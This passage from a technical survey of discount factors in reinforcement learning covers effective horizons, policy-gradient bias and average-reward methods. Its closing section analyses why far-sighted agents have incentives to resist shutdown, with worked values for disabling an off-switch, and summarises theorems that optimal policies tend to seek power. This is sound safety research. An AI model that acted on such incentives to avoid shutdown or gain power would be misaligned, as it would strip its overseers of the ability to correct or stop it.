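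Hu and colleagues concede that using a single γ for all states and actions is coarse, and think this is why it performs worse than the best offline methods. A more precise approach is to shorten the horizon only where the model is inaccurate. In *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019), agents learn how quickly the model's errors build up around each state and choose the planning horizon there accordingly. They learned good policies from less experience than agents that had no model or used one conventionally.

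### Patient people who look impatient

Gabaix and Laibson's *Myopia and Discounting* (2017) offers a close parallel in economics. It models an agent that is perfectly patient but can only forecast future rewards with noise. The agent combines its noisy forecast of a particular reward with a general expectation about how large rewards tend to be, in the statistically best way. The noisier the forecast, the closer the combined estimate stays to the general expectation.

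Suppose that the general expectation is zero and that the variance of the noise grows in proportion to the delay t. On average, the agent's estimate of a reward is then its true size multiplied by

1/(1 + kt)

where k is the noise variance added per step, divided by the variance of the rewards themselves. This is the hyperbolic weight again, now from an agent with no impatience and no fear that the process will stop. With k = 1, the agent on average makes the same choices as the earlier hyperbolic agent. It first prefers the reward of 15 at step 7, then switches to the reward of 10 at step 5.

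Gabaix and Laibson's agent doesn't want to commit itself in advance, because its later choice rests on better forecasts than its earlier plan did. Someone who watched these choices, though, would probably blame a lack of self-control. The theory also predicts that people who are better at forecasting, or more experienced in the matter at hand, should look more patient, just as the guidance discount rises with the amount of data. But this agent discounts each forecast according to how noisy it is, while a guidance discount applies the same factor to everything at each step.

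### Game-playing agents

Most researchers in deep reinforcement learning, which uses large neural networks to represent policies and values, set γ by habit and experiment. In *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (2015), Mnih and colleagues trained their Atari agent with γ = 0.99 in every game. The agent chose an action every fourth frame, or 15 times a second, so its effective horizon was under seven seconds. They judged it by its score over whole games, which lasted minutes, so 0.99 was what Jiang and colleagues call a guidance discount.

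If the best horizon grows as an agent's knowledge improves, one might raise γ during training. Amit and colleagues trace this idea to Prokhorov and Wunsch in 1997. In Atari-style deep Q-learning, where a network estimates the value of each action, gradually raising γ to its final level can considerably reduce the number of learning steps. Raising γ while also changing the learning rate has outperformed the original fixed setting in several games.

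OpenAI used a rising schedule in 2018 for OpenAI Five, its team of Dota 2 players. It raised γ from 0.998 to 0.9997 during training. With steps of 0.133 seconds, the half-life of a reward went from 46 seconds to about five minutes. (The effective horizons are longer, at about 67 seconds and 7.4 minutes.)

Other designers avoid choosing a single value. DeepMind's Agent57, from 2020, trains 32 policies that differ in their discount factors and in how strongly they favour exploration. A separate controller picks among them based on how well they have been scoring in the current game. Agent57 was the first agent to beat the standard human benchmark in all 57 Atari games of a widely used test set, though the choice of horizon was only one of several improvements. Fedus and colleagues developed a method that learns values for many discount factors at once to compute hyperbolically discounted values.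 They found that learning the extra values often improved an Atari agent's play even when the agent acted on only one of them. Predicting rewards on many time scales seems to help the network learn something useful about the game.

A horizon can also be too short for the task, and then the remedy is to lengthen it. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2025) trained agents to adjust the population size of a genetic algorithm during its search. Episodes lasted about 150 steps on medium-sized problems and longer on larger ones, exceeding the 100-step effective horizon of the customary γ = 0.99. The table shows the average cost of solving a larger problem under the best policy each agent found (lower is better). A policy derived from theory has an average cost of 6.24.

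| Learning method and reward design | γ = 0.99 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Q-learning, plain reward | 7.05 | 5.86 |
| Deep Q-learning, reward divided by problem size | 6.82 | 5.71 |
| Deep Q-learning, reward shifted to encourage exploration | 5.72 | 5.90 |
| PPO, plain reward | 7.81 | 7.65 |
| PPO, reward divided by problem size | 7.41 | 6.86 |

Removing the discount helped deep Q-learning under the first two reward designs but hurt it under the third, which adds a constant to every reward. A constant b changes every value by up to b/(1−γ), which grows without limit as γ approaches 1, and Nguyen and colleagues suspect that this destabilises the network. PPO, a policy-gradient method, performed worse than the theoretical policy with or without the discount. It learns directly from the returns of whole episodes, and those returns varied far more between episodes at γ = 1. So the best γ depended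 on the learning method and the reward design as well as the length of the task.

### When the length of a step changes

γ is a weight per step, so an engineer who makes an agent act more often has to raise γ to keep the same horizon in seconds, as with the robot's control loop.

Holme, Rabault and colleagues (2026), in *Timescale Separation Enables Deep Reinforcement Learning Control of Rotating Detonation Engine Mode Transitions*, faced this problem with a simulated engine in which waves of detonation race round a ring-shaped chamber. They wanted to compare controllers that acted every 0.25 time units with others that acted as rarely as every 8. With γ = 0.99 throughout, the horizon would have ranged from 25 time units to 800. They set

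γ = 1 − Δt/T

instead, where Δt is the time between actions and T is the horizon they wanted, here 10 time units. This gives γ = 0.975 for the fastest controllers and 0.2 for the slowest. They report that training went better than with a fixed γ.

Another natural rule is γ = e^(−Δt/T), which generalizes taking the square root of γ when the step is halved. The two rules nearly agree for short steps but differ for long ones. With Δt = 8, the exponential rule gives 0.45 instead of 0.2. It gives a reward 8 time units away the same weight at every speed, while the rule of Holme and colleagues keeps the effective horizon at exactly 10 time units. Which rule is better depends on which of these the designer wants to hold constant.

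The fast problem remains harder than the slow one under either rule. A controller that acts every 0.25 time units takes 40 actions within the horizon, and any of them could have caused a given reward. Holme and colleagues reduced this difficulty by letting the controller observe and act in a frame that moves with the waves. In that frame the waves barely move, so the controller can act less often and still track them.

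### Mixing horizons and aiming at distant goals

Samiei and colleagues found that the best γ differed between grid tasks, and they also built an agent designed to find the right horizon itself. It learns several sets of action values, each with its own γ from 0.5 to 1. A small network takes the current state as input and assigns a weight to each set, and the agent acts on the weighted average. Training adjusts the network to reduce prediction errors calculated with γ = 1. In effect, the evaluation discount is 1 and the agent learns its guidance discount, which can differ from state to state.

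Samiei and colleagues trained the agent on three tasks in a row, with 4,000 episodes of each. The third task has a prize worth 36 points that disappears after a time limit, and scattered smaller rewards worth 4 points in total. The agent collected the large prize in all ten training runs, and its total score stayed between 36 and 40. It was less reliable at finding the right horizon, and in five of the runs it gave most weight to discount factors that do worse on this task when used alone. In some of these cases it still got the prize where an ordinary agent with the same γ had failed, so the mixture must be doing something other than picking the best single horizon. The tasks are small grids and the agent stores its values in a table, so whether the method works with neural networks is still open.

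A horizon can also do harm when an agent learns to reach goals. Goal-conditioned agents take a goal as an input along with the current state. A common way to train them is to pick a later state from a recorded run and treat it as if it had been the goal all along. The discount factor often sets how far ahead to pick, with a state k steps later chosen with probability proportional to γ^k, so a high γ means training on more distant goals.

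Zhou, Dong and Kao (2026), in *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning*, asked whether training on distant goals makes agents worse at reaching nearby ones. To keep the test's difficulty constant, they had a perfect planner break every task into subgoals a fixed number of steps away. Agents that learned by imitating the recorded actions still got much worse as their training goals became more distant. The decline was smaller for agents trained by reinforcement learning and varied by method.

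Their explanation is that a distant goal gives the agent less information about what to do now than a near one. If the goal is to have three blocks in certain places, a robot could move the blocks in any of six orders, so the goal doesn't determine which block to pick up first. A goal two seconds away usually does. Zhou and colleagues prove that the information a future state provides about the present action never increases with distance, provided the recorded behaviour depends only on the current state. They also found that networks trained on distant goals respond less to the goal and more to the current state, even when the goal is close.

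More recordings of the same kind would leave distant goals just as uninformative, so this problem differs from the overfitting that Jiang and colleagues described. Distance alone isn't the cause either, since some agents did well when their training included distant goals along with plenty of close ones, and all of them got worse when Zhou and colleagues mixed in goals unrelated to the recorded actions. To address the problem, Zhou and colleagues train a second agent on close goals only, and teach the long-range agent to react to small changes in its inputs as the short-range one does. This improved results across 16 environments, most in tasks with several objects.

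### A different "effective horizon"

Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan use "effective horizon" in a different sense in *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023). They ask how many steps an agent has to search ahead to find the best next action if it estimates the value of everything after those steps by acting at random. Their measure combines that depth with the number of random continuations the agent needs to average to tell the actions apart. It describes how hard a problem is to learn, whereas 1/(1−γ) depends only on γ.

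The two numbers can differ greatly. In the two-loop example with γ = 0.999, the usual effective horizon is 1,000 steps, but a search one step deep is enough, given enough random continuations, because going right is the better first move even if the agent acts at random afterward. Laidlaw and colleagues compared their measure with the performance of deep reinforcement learning on 155 deterministic environments, most of them from video games. The algorithms tended to succeed where the action that looked best under random play was also the best under optimal play, and to fail where it wasn't. A long horizon in the usual sense therefore doesn't have to make a problem hard, and a designer who lowers γ to make learning easier may give up distant rewards without any benefit.

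## Since 2014: does discounted reinforcement learning have an objective?

A guidance discount makes sense only if there is some other measure of success, such as lines cleared in Tetris. In continuing tasks, researchers often use the discounted values themselves as the measure. Naik and colleagues, whose 2019 paper supplied the two-loop example, argue that this fails when the agent can't represent every policy. One of them, Richard Sutton, had made a related argument with Andrew Barto in section 10.4 of their textbook *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction* (2018). A separate dispute, which began in 2014, is about whether the usual policy-gradient methods follow the gradient of any objective.

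### Better in one state, worse in another

An optimization problem needs a set of candidates and a number that says how good each candidate is. Here the candidates are policies, but a policy has a separate discounted value for every state. The usual definition avoids choosing among states by calling a policy π* optimal if it does at least as well as every other policy π everywhere:

v_π*(s) ≥ v_π(s) for every state s and every policy π

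This puts policies in only a partial order. If one policy has a higher value in some states and a lower value in others, neither ranks above the other. This isn't a problem when the agent can store a separate action for every state, because Bellman and Dreyfus proved in 1959 that some policy has the highest value in all states at once.

Large problems have too many states to handle each one separately, so designers use function approximation, which represents a policy or value function with fewer parameters than there are states. The agent then has to treat some states alike, and it may be unable to represent the policy that is best in every state.

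For example, suppose an agent alternates between two states, A and B, whatever it does, and cannot tell them apart. Action x gives a reward of 2 in A and 0 in B. Action y gives 0 in A and 3 in B. If γ = 0.5 and the agent always chooses x, then V(A) = 2 + 0.5·V(B) and V(B) = 0.5·V(A), so V(A) ≈ 2.67 and V(B) ≈ 1.33. The table compares this policy with two others.

| Policy | Value in A | Value in B | Average reward |
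|---|---|---|---|
| Always x | 2.67 | 1.33 | 1 |
| Always y | 2 | 4 | 1.5 |
| x in A, y in B | 4.67 | 5.33 | 2.5 |

The last policy is best everywhere, but the agent can't follow it because it can't tell A from B. Of the other two, always-x is better in A and always-y is better in B. If the agent instead picks x with probability p, its value is 2 + 0.67p in A and 4 − 2.67p in B, so any change in p raises one value and lowers the other. "The best representable policy" is therefore undefined here.

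A higher γ would resolve this conflict. In A, always-y has a value of 3γ/(1−γ²) and always-x has a value of 2/(1−γ²), so always-y is better in both states when γ is above 2/3. This threshold arises because the agent can't tell the states apart. An agent that could should choose x in A and y in B at every γ, so the Blackwell discount factor of the MDP is 0. A designer therefore can't use the Blackwell discount factor to work out how high to set γ for the limited agent.

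### Weighting the states removes γ

One remedy is to average a policy's values over the states, with its stationary distribution as the natural weights. But then γ stops mattering.

To see why, write d(s) for the share of time in state s, r̄ for the policy's average reward, and W for the weighted average of its values, Σ d(s)·v(s). Each value is the expected reward in that state plus γ times the expected value of the next state. Now average both parts with the weights d. The rewards average to r̄. The next-state values average to W, because an agent whose state follows the stationary distribution now will still follow it one step later. So

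W = r̄ + γW, which gives W = r̄/(1−γ)

Dewanto and Gallagher credit this identity to a 1994 paper by Singh and colleagues. In the example, the agent spends half its time in each state. At γ = 0.5, always-x scores (2.67 + 1.33)/2 = 2, which is its average reward of 1 divided by 0.5. Always-y scores (2 + 4)/2 = 3, which is its average reward of 1.5 divided by 0.5. The scores are 10 and 15 at γ = 0.9, and 1 and 1.5 at γ = 0. Always-y scores 1.5 times as much as always-x in each case, because changing γ multiplies both scores by the same factor.

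The same argument works for any weights that depend only on delay and have a finite sum, so it doesn't cover the hyperbolic weights 1/(1+d), whose sum is infinite. Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, proves a related result for arbitrary streams of rewards. If the average reward so far and the suitably scaled discounted value of the future both converge, they converge to the same number. In the A/B example, only the average converges. Under always-x, the value multiplied by 1−γ keeps alternating between 1.33 and 0.67, and equals 1 only when averaged over the two states.

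### Why greedy algorithms still depend on γ

Although γ can't affect this ranking, an algorithm that maximises discounted value can fail to maximise average reward for some values of γ. In the two-loop example, a greedy agent goes left at γ = 0.8, even though the values averaged over the five states that each policy visits are 1 for left and 2 for right.

Always-left has the higher value in all nine states, including those in the right loop. In the last state of that loop, just before the reward of 2, always-left has a value of 3.19 and always-right 2.97. Always-left still has the lower weighted average because it never visits that state, while always-right spends a fifth of its time there. Q-learning and similar algorithms compare actions within one state, and they discount an action's effect on where the agent will be later. The identity gives that effect full weight because it averages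 each policy's values over the states that policy visits.

An algorithm could estimate discounted values and then maximise their stationary average. γ would then be a tuning parameter with no effect on the objective, and Naik and colleagues, following Sutton and Barto, think designers should treat it that way. But the algorithm would have to work out how each change to the policy changes the stationary distribution, which is difficult.

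The stationary weights also have a drawback that the argument for them omits. They rank always-right first even though always-left has the higher discounted value in every state. Any fixed set of positive weights would rank always-left above always-right. Someone who really prefers earlier rewards therefore has a good reason to reject the stationary weights.

### Starting somewhere

The simplest reply to the whole argument is to specify a starting state, or a probability for each possible one, which gives every policy a single discounted value. Pitis's axioms, which rank pairs of a starting state and a policy, fit this approach. In the A/B example at γ = 0.5, always-x is better if the probability of starting in A is above 80%, and always-y is better if it is lower.

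Naik and colleagues reject this option because it gives "undue importance to the early part of an agent's lifetime". A long-lived agent may never return to its starting states, so they see no reason to judge it by its short-term reward there.

The example supports them if the agent runs for a long time. Starting in A, always-x has the higher discounted value, 2.67 to 2. Always-x also has the higher total undiscounted reward after one step and after three, and the two tie after five. After any other number of steps, always-y is ahead, and its lead grows by half a point per step on average.

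But this is a complaint about which objective to choose, which presupposes that there is one. Whether early rewards should count for more depends on what γ stands for. If the process has a 50% chance of stopping after every step, it lasts two steps on average, and 2.67 is the expected total reward of always-x. Early rewards then deserve most of the weight because the process usually stops soon.

Real deployments are also finite. A Mars rover lands in a known place and works for a limited time, so its designers could maximise the expected total reward from landing onward, which requires neither a discount nor an infinite future. For a long enough mission, this objective will usually favour the policy with the highest average reward, as it does in the example from the sixth step on. Finite lifetimes therefore support Naik and colleagues' practical advice to maximise average reward in long-running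 tasks more than they support the claim that discounting leaves nothing to maximise.

When an agent's policies are limited, the best one from a fixed starting state may stop being best one step later. Always-x is the best available policy from A, but the agent then moves to B, where always-y is worth 4 and always-x only 1.33. A constant γ normally prevents such reversals, but here the agent can't choose x now and y next, which is the plan it would keep.

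Designers can also choose the weights directly. White has proposed multiplying the stationary weights by an "interest" in each state. Naik and colleagues treat this as a generalization of average reward, which it is, but the ranking of policies can again depend on γ. If only A is of interest, the score is half the value of A, and the best policy changes at γ = 2/3. Naik and colleagues set aside other fixed weights as an extension of the usual framework because someone has to give them to the agent, though they acknowledge that the same is true of the reward.

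### How much of the title survives

The title *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* overstates the paper's result. The paper shows that in a continuing task, the usual definition may not pick out a best policy if the agent can't represent the policy that is best in every state and nobody has specified how much each state matters. The abstract includes most of these qualifications.

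When an agent stores a separate value for each state, discounted reinforcement learning is an ordinary optimization problem. Maximizing any positively weighted sum of these values gives a policy that is best in every state. Episodic tasks have a starting state or a distribution over starting states, so they have an objective even when the agent uses function approximation.

Average reward doesn't always give each policy a single number either. If each state in the A/B example leads back to itself, the agent stays where it starts. Always-x then has an average reward of 2 in A and 0 in B, while always-y has 0 in A and 3 in B. Neither policy is better in both states, so the policies are only partially ordered even without discounting. Naik and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the long-run share of time in each state doesn't depend on where the agent starts. That assumption is reasonable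 for many tasks, but the advantage they claim for average reward depends on it.

### The missing factor in policy gradients

In episodic tasks the objective is clear, yet many popular algorithms don't follow its gradient. For an agent that maximises its discounted return from the start of an episode, the gradient is

E[ Σ γ^t · ψ(S_t, A_t) · Q(S_t, A_t) ]

where the sum runs over the steps t of an episode, ψ is the change to the parameters that makes the chosen action more likely, and Q is the discounted return that the agent can expect after that action.

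The discount appears twice here. The discount inside Q reduces the credit an action gets for later rewards, and the factor γ^t outside Q gives less weight to decisions made later in the episode. Most implementations keep the discount inside Q and drop γ^t.

Thomas (2014), in *Bias in Natural Actor-Critic Algorithms*, found this omission in several algorithms whose inventors had said they followed the true gradient. Actor-critic methods combine an actor, which chooses actions, with a critic, which estimates values. The "natural" versions measure the size of a change to the policy by how much it alters the policy's behaviour rather than its parameters.

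To show the effect, Thomas used a task in which a position moves from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, whatever the agent does. At each step, the agent chooses a number and receives a penalty equal to the square of the difference between that number and the position. The agent's policy has one parameter, the average of the numbers it chooses, which is the same at every step. Without discounting, the best average is about 0.5. With discounting, it is lower because early positions count for more. It is about 0.45 at γ = 0.995 and 0.01 at γ = 0.5. Algorithms that included γ^t found these lower values, while most of those that omitted it stayed near 0.5 at every γ.

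So the usual update behaved here as if the objective were undiscounted. Thomas proves that in continuing tasks this update follows the natural gradient of average reward under certain conditions, such as when the policy does not affect how often each state occurs. The A/B example meets this condition, and there the update moves the agent towards always-y at every γ, even when the agent starts in A with γ = 0.5 and the discounted objective favours always-x.

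Practitioners have a good reason to leave out γ^t. At γ = 0.99, a decision at step 500 would have a weight of 0.7%, so the agent would learn almost nothing from the later part of a long episode. Thomas derived algorithms with the correct weights but recommended them only when maximising the discounted objective is absolutely critical.

### An update that climbs no hill

In *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, Nota and Thomas (2019) prove that the usual update need not be the gradient of any objective. Their example has two decisions. In the first state, the agent can stop or go on. If it goes on, it chooses between a reward of 1 and no reward, and then the episode ends. The agent goes on with probability p₁ and then collects the reward with probability p₂, and each probability has its own parameter.

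The usual update weights the reward by γ when adjusting the first decision, because the reward is one step away, and weights the same reward by 1 when adjusting the second. The true discounted gradient would use γ for both.

If an update is the gradient of some function, that function's net change around any closed loop must be zero. Suppose γ = 0.5 and both probabilities start at 0.2. Raising p₁ to 0.8 would increase the function by 0.06, and then raising p₂ to 0.8 would increase it by 0.48. Returning p₁ to 0.2 would decrease it by 0.24, and returning p₂ to 0.2 would decrease it by 0.12. The net change is 0.18 even though both probabilities are back where they started, so no such function exists. The discrepancy is proportional to 1−γ and disappears at γ = 1.

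An update can be useful without being a gradient. Temporal-difference learning, for example, isn't generally a gradient method but has convergence guarantees in important cases. Nota and Thomas therefore ask whether the usual update at least leads to a tolerable policy, and they construct a case in which it leads to the worst one.

In this case γ = 0 and the agent has to use the same probabilities in every state. In the first state, action 1 gives a reward of 1 and action 2 gives −1. In the second state, action 1 gives −2, followed by 100, and action 2 gives 2, followed by −100. Always choosing action 1 gives the highest immediate reward at the start and the highest total reward, 99.

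The update uses only the immediate reward, which is higher by 2 for action 1 in the first state and higher by 4 for action 2 in the second. Because both states get equal weight, the update makes action 2 more likely, and its probability approaches 1 as training continues. The reward at the start then approaches −1 and the total approaches −99, the lowest possible values of the discounted and undiscounted objectives. If the update included the factor γ^t, only the first state would count at γ = 0, and the agent would learn action 1.

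A revision of October 2026 clarifies that the worst policy is a limit, not a fixed point. The parameter keeps moving towards minus infinity, so the agent approaches the policy without reaching it, but the practical outcome is just as bad. Setting γ = 0 keeps the arithmetic short, and Nota and Thomas say that similar cases exist at 0.99 or above if episodes are long enough. A policy shared across states is plausible because function approximation often forces an agent to act the same way in different states.

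They also examined the papers behind all eight policy-gradient algorithms in a popular software library, including PPO. All eight left out γ^t, and only one paper said so. Two papers made false statements about which gradient their algorithms followed. However, the theorem doesn't cover the complete algorithms, because some reuse old data or add a bonus for unpredictable actions, which changes the update.

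Nota (2022), in *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods*, interprets the usual update more favourably, as the gradient of the undiscounted total plus an error whose size is at most a constant times 1−γ. If the designer raises γ towards 1 quickly enough as the learning steps shrink, the undiscounted gradient approaches zero, as it would under ordinary gradient ascent.

This justifies a rising schedule for γ, but it gives little indication of whether a fixed 0.99 is high enough. The constant depends on how strongly the policy can affect which states the agent reaches. The proof's estimate of that effect is multiplied at every step by the number of states times the number of actions, so with ten states and two actions it grows twentyfold each time. Nota calls the estimate crude and needs it only to show that some finite constant exists.

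### Why the wrong update works

None of this explains why the usual update works so well. *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Zhang, Laroche and colleagues, 2022) investigates why through experiments with PPO on six simulated robots, with 30 training runs per setting.

Zhang and colleagues first took total undiscounted reward as the goal, which is how most researchers score these robots. In theory, the critic should then use γ = 1, but the best of the five discount factors they tried was always below 1, and γ = 1 usually reduced performance. A lower discount factor helps partly by reducing noise, as in Baxter and Bartlett's work, but Zhang and colleagues suspected that a long horizon also makes it harder for a neural network to learn useful features.

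To separate the two effects, they gave the critic extra samples of what could happen next from each state. If noise were the only problem, the extra samples should help, or at least do no harm. That was roughly the result at γ = 0.99, but at γ = 1 the extra samples caused a large drop in performance in four of the six tasks. The samples led to states on which the critic had not trained, so the drop suggests that its estimates generalise worse at γ = 1. This evidence is indirect, but it fits their view that γ trades bias against both noise and the difficulty of learning good features.

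Zhang and colleagues then took the discounted return as the goal, which makes leaving out γ^t a mistake. They suggest that leaving it out helps anyway, because training on late states teaches the network features that are also useful for early ones. To test where this stops helping, they built tasks in which the reward changes sign after a certain step, so that what the network learns late in the episode is wrong for the beginning. On these tasks, the version with γ^t did better.

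*Correcting discount-factor mismatch in on-policy policy gradient methods* (2023) proposes a method meant to remove the bias without discarding late data. The method collects experience as usual and adds a correction for how often each state occurs.

### Subtracting the average reward

For continuing tasks, Naik and colleagues gave two reasons in 2019 why simply raising γ isn't enough. Nobody knows in advance how high is high enough, and most algorithms become unstable as γ approaches 1. Naik, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Centering*, tackle the instability. They start from a formula that goes back to Blackwell:

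v(s) = r̄/(1−γ) + ṽ(s) + e(s)

The first term is the same in every state. The second, the differential value ṽ(s), is how much more or less than average the agent can expect to collect after starting in s. The third is an error that vanishes as γ approaches 1. When γ is near 1, the first term is far larger than the other two, as in the machine example, where both values were close to 75.

Reward centering removes the first term by subtracting an estimate of the average reward from every reward before the agent learns from it. The paper illustrates this with a cycle of three states in which the reward is 3 on the step out of the first state and 0 on the other two steps, so the average is 1.

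| γ | Ordinary values of the three states | Centered values |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 6.15, 3.93, 4.92 | 1.15, −1.07, −0.08 |
| 0.9 | 11.07, 8.97, 9.96 | 1.07, −1.03, −0.04 |
| 0.99 | 101.01, 98.99, 99.99 | 1.01, −1.01, −0.01 |

The simplest estimate of the average reward is a running average of past rewards. That works if the agent is learning about the policy it follows, but a Q-learning agent tries some actions at random while learning about a policy that doesn't, so the running average measures the wrong policy's reward. If the estimate is wrong by k, every centered value is off by k/(1−γ). In one test, the policy under study earned 0.25 per step and the policy that collected the data earned about 0.5, so at γ = 0.99 the running average would leave an error of about 25 in every value.

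Naik and colleagues therefore adjust the estimate with the same error that trains the values:

δ = R − r̄ + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here R is the reward and r̄ is now an estimate of the average reward. Each step adds αδ to Q(s, a) and ηαδ to r̄, where α and η set the speed of learning.

They tested this on a task in which an agent accepts or rejects jobs of different priority for a limited number of servers. Without centering, the typical size of the learned values rose from 4.8 at γ = 0.5 to 1,434 at γ = 0.999, and learning got worse at high γ. With centering, the typical size stayed below 0.6, and performance kept improving up to γ = 1 for a wide range of settings. Adding a constant between −8 and 8 to all the rewards strongly affected ordinary Q-learning but barely affected the centered version. Tasks with function approximation, such as balancing a pendulum, gave similar results.

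Later evidence also favours the method. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) applied centering to several deep-learning algorithms, and in one of its averages over simulated-robot tasks, reward per step was about 11% higher with it.

Centering doesn't change what a discounted agent prefers, so at γ = 0.8 the agent in the two-loop example still goes left. But centering makes it practical to use a γ close or equal to 1. At γ = 1 the centered values are the differential values, the agent maximises average reward, and the designer no longer has to guess a threshold.

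Reward centering also makes it easier to change γ during training. When γ goes from 0.99 to 0.999, an ordinary learner has to raise all its estimates about tenfold, whereas centered values hardly change. The method isn't suitable for episodic tasks. If an agent receives a reward of −1 per step until it reaches a goal, centering turns every reward into 0, and the agent no longer gains anything by reaching the goal sooner.

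### Learning without a discount

Algorithms that maximise average reward directly remain less common than discounted ones. Naik thinks this is probably because discounting also works for episodic problems, which most researchers study. Recent work addresses technical gaps that discounting had let people avoid.

One gap is that differential values aren't unique. Adding the same number to every state's value leaves the differences between the values unchanged, so the equations that define the values have infinitely many solutions. *Bridging the Gap Between Average and Discounted TD Learning* (2026) notes that, as a result, an earlier method can settle on different values in different runs. The paper's algorithm addresses this by drawing samples from two independent copies of the process at each update, and a variant needs only one copy.

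Actions that take different amounts of time cause another difficulty, because a simple average of their reward rates gives the wrong overall rate. If an agent earns 10 in one hour and then 10 in the next ten hours, it has earned 20 in eleven hours, or about 1.8 per hour. This is the harmonic mean of the two hourly rates, 10 and 1, whereas their ordinary average is 5.5. *A Harmonic Mean Formulation of Average Reward Reinforcement Learning in SMDPs* (2026) builds a learning method on this kind of average. For deep reinforcement learning, *Average-Reward Soft Actor-Critic* (2025) adapts soft actor-critic, one of the eight algorithms that Nota and Thomas reviewed, to average reward.

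Average reward is hardest to use when different starting points lead to separate regions with different averages. *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs* (2026) breaks such problems into a hierarchy of smaller ones. But if the agent can't tell the regions apart, no learning method can determine whether an average of 2 in one region is better than 3 in the other, so the designer still has to decide how much each starting point counts.

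## Since 2019: far-sighted agents, power and shutdown

Average reward and a γ close to 1 both give the distant future nearly full weight. An agent can collect distant rewards only if it is still running, so a far-sighted agent has a reason to resist shutdown that a short-sighted one largely lacks. Researchers who worry about capable AI agents have turned this observation into theorems, and critics dispute how much the theorems prove.

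### What staying on is worth

Suppose an agent earns 1 on every step while it runs and 0 once it is off, and its operators plan to switch it off in 10 steps. If it prevents the shutdown, it gains every reward from that point on:

γ¹⁰ + γ¹¹ + γ¹² + … = γ¹⁰/(1−γ)

The discounted value of staying on is the largest immediate reward that an agent would give up to do so. It is about 0.002 at γ = 0.5, 3.5 at γ = 0.9 and 90 at γ = 0.99. If disabling the off-switch means giving up a reward of 5, only the agent with γ = 0.99 will do it. An agent that maximises average reward would give up any finite amount, because a one-off loss doesn't change its long-run average.

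| γ | Shutdown due in 1 step | In 10 steps | In 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.002 | almost 0 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 3.5 | 0.0003 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 90 | 37 |
| 0.999 | 999 | 990 | 905 |

The value of staying on rises as the shutdown approaches. An agent with γ = 0.9 has almost no reason to resist a shutdown 100 steps away, but it would give up to 9 units of reward to prevent one that is a single step away. A low γ therefore delays resistance as well as weakening it, and the delay helps most if late resistance is difficult.

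If the reward for running were −1 per step, the agent would give up the same amounts of reward to be off. If γ reflects a risk of stopping that the agent can't affect, staying on is worth less at a low γ because the agent would probably stop soon anyway.

### Measuring power

The calculation above assumes a particular reward. A more general claim, which philosophers call instrumental convergence, is that some intermediate goals, such as staying on and acquiring resources, help with almost any final goal. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, put part of this claim into mathematics. In the final version of 2021, they keep the environment fixed and vary the reward function. They define the power of a state as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over reward functions:

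POWER(s, γ) = ((1−γ)/γ) · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

R is a reward function drawn from some distribution, and V* is the value of state s under the best policy for R. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for starting in s, which the agent can't influence. The factor in front makes the weights on later rewards add up to 1, so POWER stays finite as γ approaches 1.

For example, suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. An agent that is off can only stay off, so its POWER is the average of one draw, or 1/2. An agent that can stay in either of two states will settle in the better one, so its POWER is the average of the larger of two draws, or 2/3. Neither number depends on γ.

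In a third case, the agent can stay in its present state but must return after each visit to the other state. Its POWER is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1+γ), which falls from 2/3 at γ = 0 to 7/12 at γ = 1. A short-sighted agent loses nothing by having to return, because it counts only the next step.

### What holds at every γ and what holds near 1

Turner and colleagues prove results about "most" reward functions, using "most" in a technical sense. They take any reward function and consider every way of reassigning its rewards among the states. One action tends to be optimal over another if, for every reward function, at least as many reassignments favour the first action as favour the second.

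Suppose an agent can either shut down for good or enter a corridor, where it can stay or move on to one of three rooms and remain there. If the rewards for shutdown, the corridor and each room are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the probability that shutting down is best is 0.5 − 0.3γ. When all values are multiplied by 1−γ, shutting down is worth one random draw, and entering the corridor is worth the corridor's reward plus γ times any gain from moving on. The corridor's reward averages 0.5 and the best reward among the corridor and three rooms averages 0.8, so the gain averages 0.3. A random draw exceeds a number x between 0 and 1 with probability 1−x, so the probability that shutting down is best is 1 − (0.5 + 0.3γ).

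| γ | Shutdown is best, 3 rooms | Shutdown is best, 98 rooms |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 35% | 25.5% |
| 0.9 | 23% | 5.9% |
| 0.99 | 20.3% | 1.5% |
| approaching 1 | 20% | 1% |

Proposition 6.9 in the paper covers this example at every γ. In the corridor, the agent can stay in one state forever, exactly as it would after shutdown, but it also has other options. If a reward function favours shutdown, swapping the rewards of the shutdown state and the corridor gives one that favours the corridor. Shutdown can therefore never be favoured by a majority of reward functions. By a similar argument, the corridor has at least as much POWER as shutdown under most distributions of rewards.

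The proposition applies only if the copy matches step by step. If the agent had to walk through the corridor without stopping, nothing on that side would match "one state forever, starting now", and the proposition would not apply. Turner and colleagues say the required symmetries are hard to satisfy.

Corollary 6.14 needs much less structure, but it concerns agents that maximise average reward. If such an agent can reach at least three states where it could stay forever, then for any one of them, most reward functions make it better to end up elsewhere. A shutdown state is one of these, and because it has no exit, the agent can end up elsewhere only by never entering it. The length of the route to the alternatives doesn't affect average reward. In Pac-Man, letting a ghost catch the player leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive leaves thousands of places to end up. Most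 reward functions therefore favour staying alive, although few resemble the game's real score.

Turner and colleagues prove that POWER changes continuously as γ drops just below 1, so an action that leads to strictly more POWER at γ = 1 also does so at any γ close enough to 1. They leave open whether the same is true of the tendency to be optimal.

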